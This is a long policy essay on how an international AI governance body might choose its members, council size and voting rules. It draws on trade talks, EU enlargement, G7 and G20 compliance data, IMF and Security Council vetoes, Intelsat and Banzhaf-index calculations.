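Governments are more likely to carry out rules they helped to write. The Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime is open to countries outside Europe and had 76 parties by late 2024, but the invitation to sign a finished text has evidently not persuaded everyone. Take-up is uneven in Asia and Africa, and ICT4Peace lists China, Russia, Egypt, India and Indonesia among the countries that have not joined. It thinks the council's AI convention may meet the same resistance.

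The evidence is only suggestive, because these countries may also have objected to what the cybercrime treaty says. The treaty has been useful to its 76 parties even without them, but missing countries would do more harm to a limit on training runs, since just one could host a hidden data centre or let chips through.

Some countries matter much more than others for enforcement. Malaysia hosts data centres and appears in Epoch AI's estimates as a route for smuggled chips, so a system that tracks chips would need the cooperation of its customs officers. It belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, and may reasonably ask for a seat before it polices other countries' exports. Lesotho's consent would make the agreement more legitimate, but chip tracking could work without it. The enforcement argument therefore supports early seats for countries with ports, power and data centres, but does little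 to support seats for the poorest countries.

### Whether a few large states can speak for the rest

The simplest compromise would be to add India, Brazil and perhaps South Africa or Nigeria to a small council. This would greatly increase the share of the world's population whose governments are represented. But these countries want different things. Brazil and South Africa have signed WAICO's agreement, while India has joined Pax Silica. India also hopes to build a large AI industry of its own, so a limit on training runs might deprive it of an opportunity that a country like Togo never had.

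A large state such as India that holds a seat in its own right has no mandate to represent a smaller one such as Togo. It answers to its own voters and can trade away the smaller state's interests for something it wants. A single representative is also easy to exclude, as when the United States declined to invite South Africa to the 2026 G20. The African Union's G20 seat is a better model for accountability, because the holder answers to other African governments. But the union's members must first agree on a position, which they may find as hard as EU members do.

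### Whether breadth weakens commitments

Critics of open bodies argue that agreement among very different governments tends to be vague. CSIS describes the text that set up the UN Dialogue, which left out military AI, as a "minimum common denominator". WAICO's agreement likewise commits its members to little beyond cooperation and annual dues. Larger groups also take longer to decide and cost more to run.

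Yet small groups of rich countries have not produced binding limits either. The G7's code for AI developers is voluntary, and the testing network gives its members no access to one another's models. The main obstacle has been that the United States and China do not want binding limits, and excluding Zambia would not change that.

A broad membership is a more serious problem when a body has to act quickly, so a council should set the limits on training runs while the full membership votes on changes to the treaty. The council could reserve several seats for directors whom groups of developing countries elect and can replace. A separate fund would give recipients half the votes on how to spend its money. The directors would need a budget for technical staff from the first day. Without one, a director for 27 African countries would have to judge a disputed training run using evidence that only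 the American and Chinese delegations had the experts to check.

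## Choose the size: seven members, twenty or all

Proposed bodies for sharing power over advanced AI range from a council of two governments to a forum of 193. Supporters of a small body usually argue that large ones are slow, and two calculations show why they might be.

One calculation counts the pairs of members that may need to bargain with each other. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the group. The other calculation gives the probability that a proposal passes when every member must agree to it. If each member independently accepts with probability 0.95, the proposal passes with probability 0.95ⁿ. The table applies both to groups the size of some existing bodies, though not all of these bodies need every member's consent.

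| Members | Body of that size | Pairs | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | G7 | 21 | 70% |
| 15 | UN Security Council | 105 | 46% |
| 21 | G20 | 210 | 34% |
| 35 | IAEA board | 595 | 17% |
| 193 | UN General Assembly | 18,528 | 0.005% |

On these assumptions, going from seven members to 21 multiplies the number of pairs of members by ten and halves the chance of agreement. For 193 members to be as likely to agree as seven, each would need to have about a 99.8% chance of accepting.

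### Where the calculations mislead

Countries often vote in blocs, so their decisions are not independent. If the 193 countries formed ten blocs that each accepted with probability 0.95, the proposal would pass about 60% of the time. Blocs also reduce the bargaining. If the developing countries in the G77 negotiated as one, the UN would have about 60 negotiators and 1,800 pairs of negotiators.

Members can also delegate the drafting to a chair, who writes a single text and takes comments. With 193 members, this takes 193 conversations instead of the 18,528 needed for every pair of members to talk. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the UN's AI dialogue, and the General Assembly approved the result by consensus.

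Negotiators can also change a proposal until the last objector accepts it, or offer that country a favour on something else. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which the second calculation would make almost impossible. But the recommendation is not binding, and by July 2024 fewer than a quarter of members had implemented the recommendation's policy tools, according to Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*. A large group may therefore reach agreement by asking less of its members. IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) describes the same trade-off between ambition and agreement when the G20 decides by consensus.

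Some pairs of countries matter far more than others. Togo and Bolivia have little to settle between them about AI, while a dispute between the United States and China could hold up everyone else.

### Trade talks

Trade negotiations provide some of the best data on how group size relates to negotiating speed. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The time from announcing talks to announcing a deal averaged 28 months. They used a Cox model to estimate how various factors change the rate at which unfinished talks conclude.

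The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of partners was −0.642, so each doubling cuts the rate at which talks conclude by about 36%, and going from seven partners to 21 cuts it by about half. Talks that crossed regional boundaries also concluded at about half the rate of talks within one region. Regional diversity was therefore associated with about as much delay as tripling the membership.

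The sample includes only agreements that countries eventually signed. If large groups fail more often, the study understates how much size hinders agreement. The study is also more informative about talks between two parties than about large groups. When Moser and Rose allowed two-party talks to have a separate effect, the coefficient on the number of partners fell only to −0.531, but its margin of error more than doubled. The evidence that 21 countries take longer to agree than seven is therefore fairly weak.

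Global trade talks have likewise taken longer with more participants. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But negotiators also took on more subjects over the years, so size was not the only change.

The long rounds also achieved more than most of the short ones. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* gives average tariff cuts of only 3–4% for each of the four rounds between 1949 and 1962, and 33–38% for the three larger and slower rounds that followed. The comparison is rough because the early figures cover only American tariffs. A trade deal can still be valuable if it arrives three years late, but a limit on training AI may arrive after someone has trained the model it was meant to prevent.

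### The European Union before and after 2004

The European Union grew from 15 members to 25 in May 2004, and many people expected gridlock. Researchers disagree about whether enlargement has slowed EU law-making.

Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, analysed every directive, regulation and decision the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. They found that a larger membership slowed law-making, and argued that organising a decision requires more effort when more governments take part.

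Toshkov (2017), in *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity*, compared EU laws proposed before and after the 2004 enlargement. More than 60% of the later directives passed within two years, up from slightly under 50% of the earlier ones. Across all types of law under the same procedure, the speed hardly changed. Member governments adopted about 20% fewer directives in the decade after enlargement, but the Commission adopted more of its own.

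Toshkov does not conclude that enlargement made the EU faster. The EU was also changing its procedures, for example by making more use of early agreements between the European Parliament and the member governments, and Toshkov thinks the effects of the two are extremely hard to separate. The two studies also cover different periods. Hertz and Leuffen's data stop less than three years after the 2004 enlargement, while Toshkov's start in 1994, after most of the earlier enlargements.

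Another study, *The impact of the EU enlargement on the speed of decision-making*, tried to separate the effect of enlargement from that of the procedural changes and found that law-making sped up significantly in 2004, probably in part because the new members' preferences mostly fell within the range of the old ones. Toshkov likewise found that the newcomers opposed the older members as a group in only a few areas, such as asylum and climate change. The EU also takes many decisions by qualified majority, so a single newcomer usually could not block a law.

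This suggests that what new members want matters more than their number. Adding Norway and Denmark to MacAskill's nine founders might hardly slow them down, while adding China alone could slow them a great deal.

A broader study, *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021), measured how the number of decisions made by each of 30 organisations changed relative to its own past between 1980 and 2011. It also found that the number of members had no significant effect. Organisations that made more use of majority voting became more productive in the long run.

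Their measure counts decisions without regard to how important they were or how long they took. It also compares each organisation mainly with itself, so it is better evidence about admitting a few more members than about choosing between seven and 193.

### Whether small groups keep their promises

A small group might also be better at keeping its commitments. Researchers at the University of Toronto measure how well G7 and G20 members keep theirs. For each commitment in their sample, they give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite. They convert the average score, S, into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1). A member that partly kept every commitment would score 50%, so a score of 70% does not mean that a member kept 70% of its commitments.

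The latest full G7 results come from *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), and the G20 results from *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). The table's last row averages their scores for the G7 participants other than the United States.

| | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments checked | 20 of 148 | 13 of 174 |
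| Average compliance | 80% | 70% |
| United States | 73% | 27% |
| The other six G7 countries and the EU | 81% | 84% |

The G7's overall score is ten points higher, but the gap seems to depend more on who belongs and what they promised than on how many members there are. Six of the G7 countries and the EU did slightly better on their G20 promises than on their G7 promises. The G20 average is lower because the seventh, the United States, did much worse there and because the thirteen members from outside the G7 averaged about 66%.

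Other differences are larger than the gap between the two groups. The G7 scored 96% for its 2023 summit and 92% for 2024 with the same members. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) puts the G7's long-run average at 78%, and *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) puts the G20's at 71%. Within the G20, average compliance ranges from 81% on macroeconomic policy to 48% on regional security, though the lower figure comes from a single assessment.

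The researchers also choose which commitments to check, and prefer those that members can at least partly carry out within a year. This makes the scores a poor guide to harder promises, such as one to stop a company's training run. Kirton reports 92% compliance with the G7's AI commitments, but from only four assessments. One of these covered a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", on which the group scored 100%.

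G20 members think the group has become less effective and has too many working groups, according to The Citizen's *G20@20 report*. Growth in membership is an unlikely cause, because only the African Union has joined since the leaders' summits began in 2008. According to Kirton's summary of the official review, the causes are geopolitics, a broader agenda and too little continuity between presidencies. An AI body of any size could avoid the last two problems by keeping to a narrow task and employing permanent staff.

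Small groups may still be better at drafting detailed texts. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, think the G7's code of conduct for AI developers offers a more concrete way forward than the UN's broad processes, which could be slow to respond if they lack resources. But they warn that clubs can prompt outsiders to form rival organisations, and suggest that China's proposal for WAICO can be seen as a counterpart to the G7. Negotiations between rival clubs could then take years, even if each club reached its own agreement quickly.

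### Proceeding without the United States in Johannesburg

The G20 works by consensus, yet in November 2025 it issued a declaration without the United States, its most powerful member. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and told other governments not to sign a joint text, according to *South Africa's G20 Presidency* (IPS, 2025). South Africa, which held the presidency, issued the declaration anyway at the start of the first session. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, counts all 20 other members as supporters, while IPS counts 19. The difference may be Argentina, whose president, an ally of Donald Trump, did not attend.

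The G20 has no treaty that settles whether an absent member can block a text, so South Africa could treat consensus as agreement among the members who attended. A body with written rules would have less freedom to do this, unless its rules already covered boycotts.

The declaration contained 195 commitments, more than the G20's average of 171, but Kirton judged 70% of them weak. Governments mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. Only five commitments concerned AI, and most of those were unambitious and focused on Africa. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* welcomed the declaration's emphasis on AI for development, but noted that G20 declarations are non-binding and often aspirational. Polity's *On paper it was Africa's G20* (2025) reports that one diplomat called the G20 a "ginger group", meant to encourage action in other forums.

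How useful the declaration is without the United States depends on the subject. The other members can do useful work on debt relief or clean energy, and Kirton suggests they could do more to make up for American inaction. They could not make up for it on a limit on AI training, because an agreement among everyone else would cover at most 28% of the AI compute added since 2022.

Going around an objector can also lead to retaliation. Polity called Trump's later refusal to invite South Africa to the Miami summit an unprecedented breach of G20 protocol. An AI body could still use the Johannesburg method for tasks that willing members can do without the objector, such as agreeing on a common format for reporting accidents.

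### How long agreement takes and how fast AI changes

Developers can replace their leading models within months. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, went from a preview in April 2026 to version 5 in June and version 5.1 by September. The UN scientific panel estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. The table gives the durations of several international processes, and the last column shows how much task length would grow in the same time if that rate held.

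| Process | Governments | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First global trade round | 23 | 6 months | About 2 to 3 times |
| UN AI dialogue, from approval to first meeting | 193 | 11 months | 3 to 7 times |
| WAICO, from proposal to first signatures | 29 | 12 months | 3 to 8 times |
| EU directives proposed after the 2004 enlargement | 25 or more | 24 months for about 60% of them | 11 to 64 times |
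| Average regional trade agreement | 2 or more | 28 months | 16 to 128 times |

The 193 governments in the UN dialogue took about as long to hold their first meeting as WAICO's first 29 signatories took to sign an agreement. The comparison favors the UN, because attending a dialogue committed governments to very little, but it shows that a large body can move fairly quickly when it asks little of its members.

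Even the fastest process in the table would be too slow to deal with a particular model. The body would do better to agree in advance on who can act and what evidence they need than to negotiate a new agreement for each model.

### Emergencies and rules

An emergency decision has to take effect before the harm occurs. If an inspector found an undeclared training run, for instance, or thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model, the body would have days or perhaps hours to respond. National governments can already move at this speed, as the American order against Anthropic's two models showed in June 2026.

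Some rules can wait much longer. If members take a year to agree on a format for reporting accidents, developers can use several formats in the meantime with little harm. Consulting more countries may also improve the rules, since a country that helps draft them can point out that a test works badly in its languages.

Delay is a bigger problem for a limit on training, because a fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites a threefold gain each year. At that rate, after 28 months of talks, developers could legally train models that would have needed about 13 times the limit at the start. The body could reduce this problem by letting a council update the limit.

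Acting quickly also has risks. A false alarm could stop a harmless training run and cost its developer a lot of money, and a government might use an emergency order to hold back a rival. A small group should therefore be able to order a short halt, perhaps for two weeks, that ends unless a larger council confirms it. The damage from a mistaken two-week halt is usually easier to repair than the damage from the release of stolen weights.

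### A large assembly with a small council

The usual compromise is to let every country join an assembly and give urgent work to a smaller council. The IAEA's roughly 180 member states meet once a year in a General Conference. Its 35-member Board of Governors normally meets several times a year and can hold special sessions.

The board reserves 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten most advanced members, then adds the most advanced state from each of the eight regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with seats for each region.

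Only the United States and China have developers at the frontier, so if an AI body copied the phrase "most advanced" to choose ten states, eight of them would have no frontier developer. The body could instead reserve some seats for frontier developers' home governments and others for governments that control essential steps in chipmaking. It would also need a published measure for both, because a council that chooses its own successors has a reason to favour its current members.

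For example, a council of 15 could reserve five seats for the United States, China, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The assembly would elect the other ten members by region, and some of them would represent groups of developing countries. The council would have 105 pairs of members, compared with 595 on the IAEA's board. China would probably object to Taiwan's seat. If it did, the body would need another binding arrangement with Taiwan over chip supplies and would have to decide whether to leave the seat empty or give it to another chip-producing country.

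Even a council of the right size can be slow. In 1993 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council less than two months after the agency had demanded a special inspection. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in Iran in August 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the Council until February 2006. The board had 35 seats both times, but in the Iranian case governments disagreed about what the evidence meant and whether to give diplomacy more time.

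An AI council could have the same disagreement over a suspicious training run, with far less time to settle it. Members could reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand on what evidence justifies a temporary halt, such as an operator's refusal to let inspectors into a large data centre. The council could then order a halt before debating the developer's intentions.

The assembly would keep the decisions that can wait, such as amending the treaty, approving the budget and electing council members. It should also receive a report after every emergency order, with sensitive technical details removed, and be able to question the council about it. Countries without a council seat could then vote out elected members who had misused their powers, but not the holders of reserved seats.

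## Choose the votes and vetoes

A council of 15 governments would achieve little if each of them could veto any decision. But if any ten could overrule the other five, the United States and China might refuse to join. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that no existing system handles this problem well, because it is hard to let a group decide efficiently and also protect each member's legitimate interests.

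Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes two costs of voting rules. Requiring more states to agree raises decision costs but lowers exploitation costs, which are what members lose when others outvote them. On a council of 15, a simple majority can overrule up to seven members, a two-thirds majority can overrule up to five, and no member can be overruled under consensus.

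The table gives one real body for each of the main rules.

| Rule | Body | What a decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | NATO | No member objects | Any member |
| Majority | UN General Assembly, most resolutions | More than half of the votes cast | Half of those voting |
| Supermajority | World Trade Organization (WTO), waivers of obligations | Three quarters of members | Just over a quarter of members |
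| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund (IMF), some major decisions | 85% of the votes | The United States, or any group with more than 15% |
| Double majority | Council of the European Union, most laws | 55% of member states, with 65% of the EU's population | 13 of the 27 states, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |

### Consensus and majority voting

Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found an abrupt and widespread increase in the use of consensus.

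One argument for consensus is that nobody can force a sovereign state to obey a vote. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models a group of countries that are free to ignore any decision, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. The argument fits AI well, because the United States could ignore a vote to halt a training run in Texas.

Forethought describes a survey in which about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations rated the organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems.

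A body can also come to rely on consensus even when its treaty allows votes. WTO members may decide by majority if they cannot agree, but in practice they wait for consensus. Lockwood Payton (2010) finds that states in the voting minority push for consensus. An AI treaty could limit this by setting a deadline after which the council must vote.

The WTO reverses the rule for trade disputes. A panel's ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so the losing country cannot block it alone. An AI council could treat inspectors' findings the same way, which would stop a government from blocking a report on its own data centres. But a country can still get around such a rule. Appointments to the WTO's appeals body needed consensus, and American objections left that body without enough judges to hear cases from December 2019. A losing country could then keep a ruling from taking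 effect by filing an appeal that nobody would hear.

In the UN General Assembly, a majority can outvote the most powerful states. Those states foresaw this and made sure that most resolutions would not bind them. Powerful states would probably demand the same limit on an AI body with equal votes and a simple majority.

### The American veto at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries in financial difficulty. A member's votes depend mainly on its quota, which is the money it commits. Quotas roughly follow the size of members' economies. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which slightly favours small states. Ethiopia, for example, has about 0.06% of the quotas and 0.09% of the votes (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*).

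The IMF can approve loans by simple majority, but major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and no other member has more than 15%, so only the United States can block a decision that needs 85% on its own.

A recent attempt to raise the IMF's resources shows how this works. In December 2023 its governors voted to increase all quotas by half, with 92.86% of the votes in favour (IMF 2023). The United States must have voted yes, because fewer than 8% of the votes were missing and it holds more than that. But the increase could take effect only after members with 85% of the quotas had also consented in writing, and the American government needs approval from Congress to consent.

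By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented to the quota increase, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which holds about 17.4%, had not, so even consent from every other member would have brought the total to only about 82.6%. The IMF moved the deadline to May 2026 and then to 15 November. A reform agreed in 2010 took more than five years to come into force, largely because of American politics.

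An AI body with a similar rule could therefore have the American president's support and still wait years for Congress to act. That delay might be tolerable for a budget increase, but not for a change to a limit on training.

The United States can also use its veto to stop changes that would end it. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, if the IMF reapplied the formula it used in 2010, China would gain more than seven percentage points of the votes and the United States would lose about 2.5. That would leave the United States with about 14%, just too little to block, on its own, decisions that need 85% of the votes. Changing the quotas is one of those decisions, so the United States can prevent the change.

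China responded partly by building its own institution. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that China produces 17.7% of the world's output but has a much smaller share of the votes at the older banks. Its discontent with this helped lead to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. The new bank's most important decisions need 75% of the votes, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

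### The permanent members' veto in the Security Council

The American veto at the IMF depends on the country's share of the votes, which can shrink, whereas the UN Charter names the five countries with a veto in the Security Council. Britain and France have kept theirs through eighty years of economic and military change. Removing a veto would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

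Smaller states also won some protection. A resolution needs nine votes out of 15, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need votes from four of the ten elected members. Seven elected members can block a resolution by withholding their votes. Forethought concludes that these two protections together make gridlock normal.

An AI agency that copied the IAEA would report breaches to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves. The Council could penalize only countries that have neither a veto nor a protector with one, and none of those countries hosts a frontier developer.

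Giving vetoes to the United States and China by name would also be risky, because AI changes so quickly that a third country might overtake one of them within a few years. Tying the veto to a measure, such as hosting a tenth of the world's AI computing power, would avoid that problem. But China's share is only about a tenth, so its veto could depend on how many smuggled chips were counted, and the two governments would argue over that count.

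### Double majorities and separate groups

Under a double majority, the same vote is counted in two ways, and a proposal must win both counts. The EU counts by population, which protects large states, and by government, which protects small ones. Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) proposed a similar system for the IMF, with one majority counted by country and the other by economic weight.

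An AI body could use computing power for the second count, but the United States has about 72% of it. If both counts needed two thirds, American support alone would satisfy the computing count. The United States could therefore veto any proposal, though it would still need to persuade most other governments to pass one. China, with only about 10%, could not block anything alone and might consider the system little better than an American-led club.

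The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, divides its 36-member council into groups. Large consumers of minerals, large investors in seabed mining and mineral exporters have four seats each, and the other 24 seats go mainly to developing states. Most major decisions need two thirds of the whole council and fail if a majority of any group opposes them. Three of the four large consumers can therefore stop a decision that every other member supports.

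This system could divide the 15-seat council described earlier into three groups: the United States and China; the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan; and the ten elected members. The United States and China could veto a decision only by voting together, because a tie within their group would not block it. Any two of the three chip suppliers could also block a decision, which would reflect their importance to enforcement.

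### How Intelsat's votes changed

MacAskill based his proposed project to build AGI partly on Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States agreed to share control of a technology it could have developed alone.

The 1964 agreement gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the satellites. Negotiators estimated that use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes.

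New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would fall in proportion. Forethought says this kept the United States above 50.5%, but reducing its published starting share of 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would give 50.6%, so the published figure may be slightly too low.

The members tried to decide unanimously. If they failed, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Japan and Australia, even if all the European members objected.

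The Europeans could therefore delay a launch for sixty days but not prevent it. This is a useful compromise for a body that builds something, because it gives objectors time to win concessions without letting them stop the project. Sixty days could be too long for an AI developer, though, so an AI version might use a week or two.

New rules took effect in 1973. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the board shared any excess equally among the others. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave the board two ways to pass an important decision if it could not agree unanimously:

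- At least four governors could pass it if they had two thirds of the votes.
- All but three governors could pass it, however many votes they had.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could keep its opponents from reaching two thirds. But on a board of 20, a decision would still pass if 17 governors supported it, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to block one. A similar quorum rule meant it couldn't stop a meeting just by staying away. To pass a decision by votes, it needed at least three other governors who together held another 26.7%.

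The agreement also created an assembly in which each state had one vote. Up to five groups of small members could each send a governor to the board, regardless of how little they had invested. These governors still had few votes, but each counted the same as any other governor under the all-but-three rule.

Most of Intelsat's early decisions were unanimous. Forethought cites Intelsat as evidence that weighted votes with supermajorities can give allies meaningful influence. That is plausible, since the rules gave the United States a reason to compromise before a vote. But the decisions could also have been unanimous because members seldom disagreed about satellites, and countries would probably disagree much more about AGI.

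The timing also favoured the United States, which had most control while the members were choosing and building the system. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, four years before the cap took effect. If an AGI project followed the same course, the allies might gain more votes only after the most important decisions had been made. They would do better to bargain at the start for influence over those decisions.

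### Votes in MacAskill's project

Votes in MacAskill's project are allocated in proportion to equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders have 15% together, 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, and 23% is for sale to later members and companies. An ordinary decision needs more than half of the votes, so the United States could make it alone. A major decision needs two thirds. The United States could block one, because everyone else together has only 48%, but it would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders' 15% would be just enough.

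These figures assume that all the equity carries votes, but companies' shares would not. Forethought does not explain whether votes that nobody can cast still count towards the total. If they drop out, the American share of the remaining votes rises. With x points removed, the United States alone has two thirds when:

52 ÷ (100 − x) ≥ 2/3, or x ≥ 22

Companies could reach that number by buying 22 of the 23 points for sale. If the reserved 10 points also carried no votes, they would need to buy only 12. The problem could arise on the first day, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages. If none had been sold and unsold equity carried no votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%.

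Counting the missing votes toward the total causes the opposite problem. If only the founders could vote at first, a major decision would need 66.7 of their 67 points. Any founder with more than about a third of a point could block it, and the eight founders other than the United States would average almost two points each. The project could begin with the United States deciding everything or with nearly every founder holding a veto, depending on whether missing votes count, which is not stated.

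MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty in the same document omits this condition. Without it, the United States could pass a major decision with the support of later members and no other founder, even if all the equity carries votes.

The list of major decisions includes which company develops the AI, what values the AI follows, when to deploy it and when to release its weights. It does not include starting a particular training run or changing the size of run that members may carry out without approval. The United States could make these two decisions alone, though a safety policy that needs a supermajority might limit them. If the project is meant to share control over AGI, the list should surely include the decision to train a much more capable model.

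A small change would give the allies more influence over everyday matters. The treaty could let the United States keep 52% of the profits but cap its votes at 49%. To pass an ordinary decision, it would then need one partner with just over 1% of the votes, and most of the other founders would have enough. The United States could still block every major decision.

### Why voting weight is not power

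A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the body that became the Council of the European Union, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg, with 6% of the votes, could change the result only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

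The Banzhaf index measures this kind of influence. For every coalition that could pass a proposal, it asks which members are decisive, meaning that the proposal would fail if they left. A member's index is:

number of times the member is decisive ÷ number of times all members are decisive

Suppose that in MacAskill's project, China buys all 23 points for sale, the eight other founders vote as one bloc, and the countries that share the reserved 10 points vote as another. A major decision needs two thirds of the votes, as in the draft treaty, so six coalitions can pass one.

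| Coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| United States, other founders | 67 | Both |
| United States, China | 75 | Both |
| United States, other founders, China | 90 | United States |
| United States, other founders, reserve countries | 77 | United States, other founders |
| United States, China, reserve countries | 85 | United States, China |
| All four | 100 | United States |

The United States is decisive six times, the other founders twice, China twice and the reserve countries never. That makes ten in all, so the American index is 60%. The next table shows the same calculation for ordinary decisions and for major decisions that also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

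| Voter | Share of votes | Power, ordinary decisions | Power, major decisions in the draft treaty | Power, major decisions in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Other eight founders | 15% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| China | 23% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Reserve countries | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Possible coalitions that can pass a decision | | 8 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

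The other founders have fewer votes than China, but under the draft treaty they have the same power, because the United States can reach two thirds with either. Adding the founders' condition, which the draft omits, would raise the other founders' power from 20% to 50% and reduce China's to zero. The condition therefore matters more to these members than several percentage points of equity would.

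The countries that share the reserve have no power under any of the three rules, but this result depends on the assumed blocs. For instance, if China bought only half of the available equity and other countries bought the rest, the reserve countries could sometimes be decisive.

The index also treats every coalition as equally likely, although the United States would vote with Canada far more often than with China. It is better for checking whether a rule gives a member any possible influence than for predicting how often that member will win.

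*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) uses the index to study the IMF and describes a proposed change under which 38 countries would have lost voting weight but gained power. It also reports Dennis Leech's earlier finding that the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests, but that this power falls steeply as the required majority rises. At 85%, many other coalitions can also block a decision, so the United States has more trouble passing its own proposals. A country that mainly wants to act should therefore prefer a lower threshold than one that mainly wants to block others.

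### Whether poorer states accept weighted votes

Developing countries began campaigning against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and many still object to their small shares at the IMF. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, found that acquiring 1% of IMF votes costs the poorest fifth of countries 26 times as much, relative to the size of their economies, as it costs the richest fifth. High-income countries hold about 70% of the votes.

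Voting power also seems to affect who benefits. Druschke and Nievas found that 67% of IMF lending goes to countries closely aligned with the G7, which have only 6% of the developing world's population. At the UN, where voting power depends less on money, only about 20% of funds go to countries aligned with the Security Council's permanent members. Druschke and Nievas caution that this pattern doesn't prove cause and effect. Still, a developing country could reasonably fear that an AI body with weighted votes would give its members' allies the best access to models.

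The International Seabed Authority is the clearest case of resistance to weighted voting. Forethought reports that its developing members would not agree to weighted voting in 1994 and that the United States stayed out as a result. Forethought is tentative about this, and the voting rules were probably not the only reason. The American government signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never approved it, and opponents also disliked other provisions, such as royalties on mining. The case supports the claim that poorer states will resist weighted votes over a shared resource more strongly than the claim that equal votes will keep the United States out.

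The development banks show that poorer states will accept weighted votes in return for something valuable. Almost every country belongs to the World Bank, even though the United States has 16.05% of the votes in its main lending arm, enough to block amendments to that arm's charter. In the arm that lends to the poorest countries, the American share is too small for a veto, at 9.56% according to the World Bank's *United States*. China's newer bank also weights votes by contribution and has about 100 members.

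Large developing countries have accepted weighted votes in a joint technology project too. ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in France, gives the EU about 46% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9% each. Votes are based on contributions, and many important decisions must be unanimous. A similar system might work for a joint AI laboratory, but every ITER member is a large economy that can pay its share.

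The right to leave may also reassure weaker members. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where majority or weighted voting meant members could be outvoted. They interpret the clauses as insurance against later changes in policy. A country that leaves a development bank loses future loans, but a country that leaves an AI body would still be exposed to any dangerous model the remaining members released.

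Powerful states do not always insist on weighted votes. In the negotiations over a proposed International Trade Organization after the Second World War, American planners asked for weighted voting when the talks threatened their priorities, then returned to equal votes once the text met their main demands (Kaya 2015). The United States might similarly accept fewer votes in an AI body if the treaty ruled out the decisions it feared most, such as forcing a developer to hand over its model weights.

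The evidence suggests that poorer states would accept weighted votes in a laboratory or fund that gave them money or access to AI. They have much less reason to accept weighted votes in a body that limits what everyone may build. A rich country that contributes money has a fair claim to decide how a laboratory spends it, but not how much risk other countries must bear.

### Different rules for different decisions

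No single voting rule would suit every decision an AI council makes, because a member could use a veto to keep a training limit in place or to let a dangerous training run continue.

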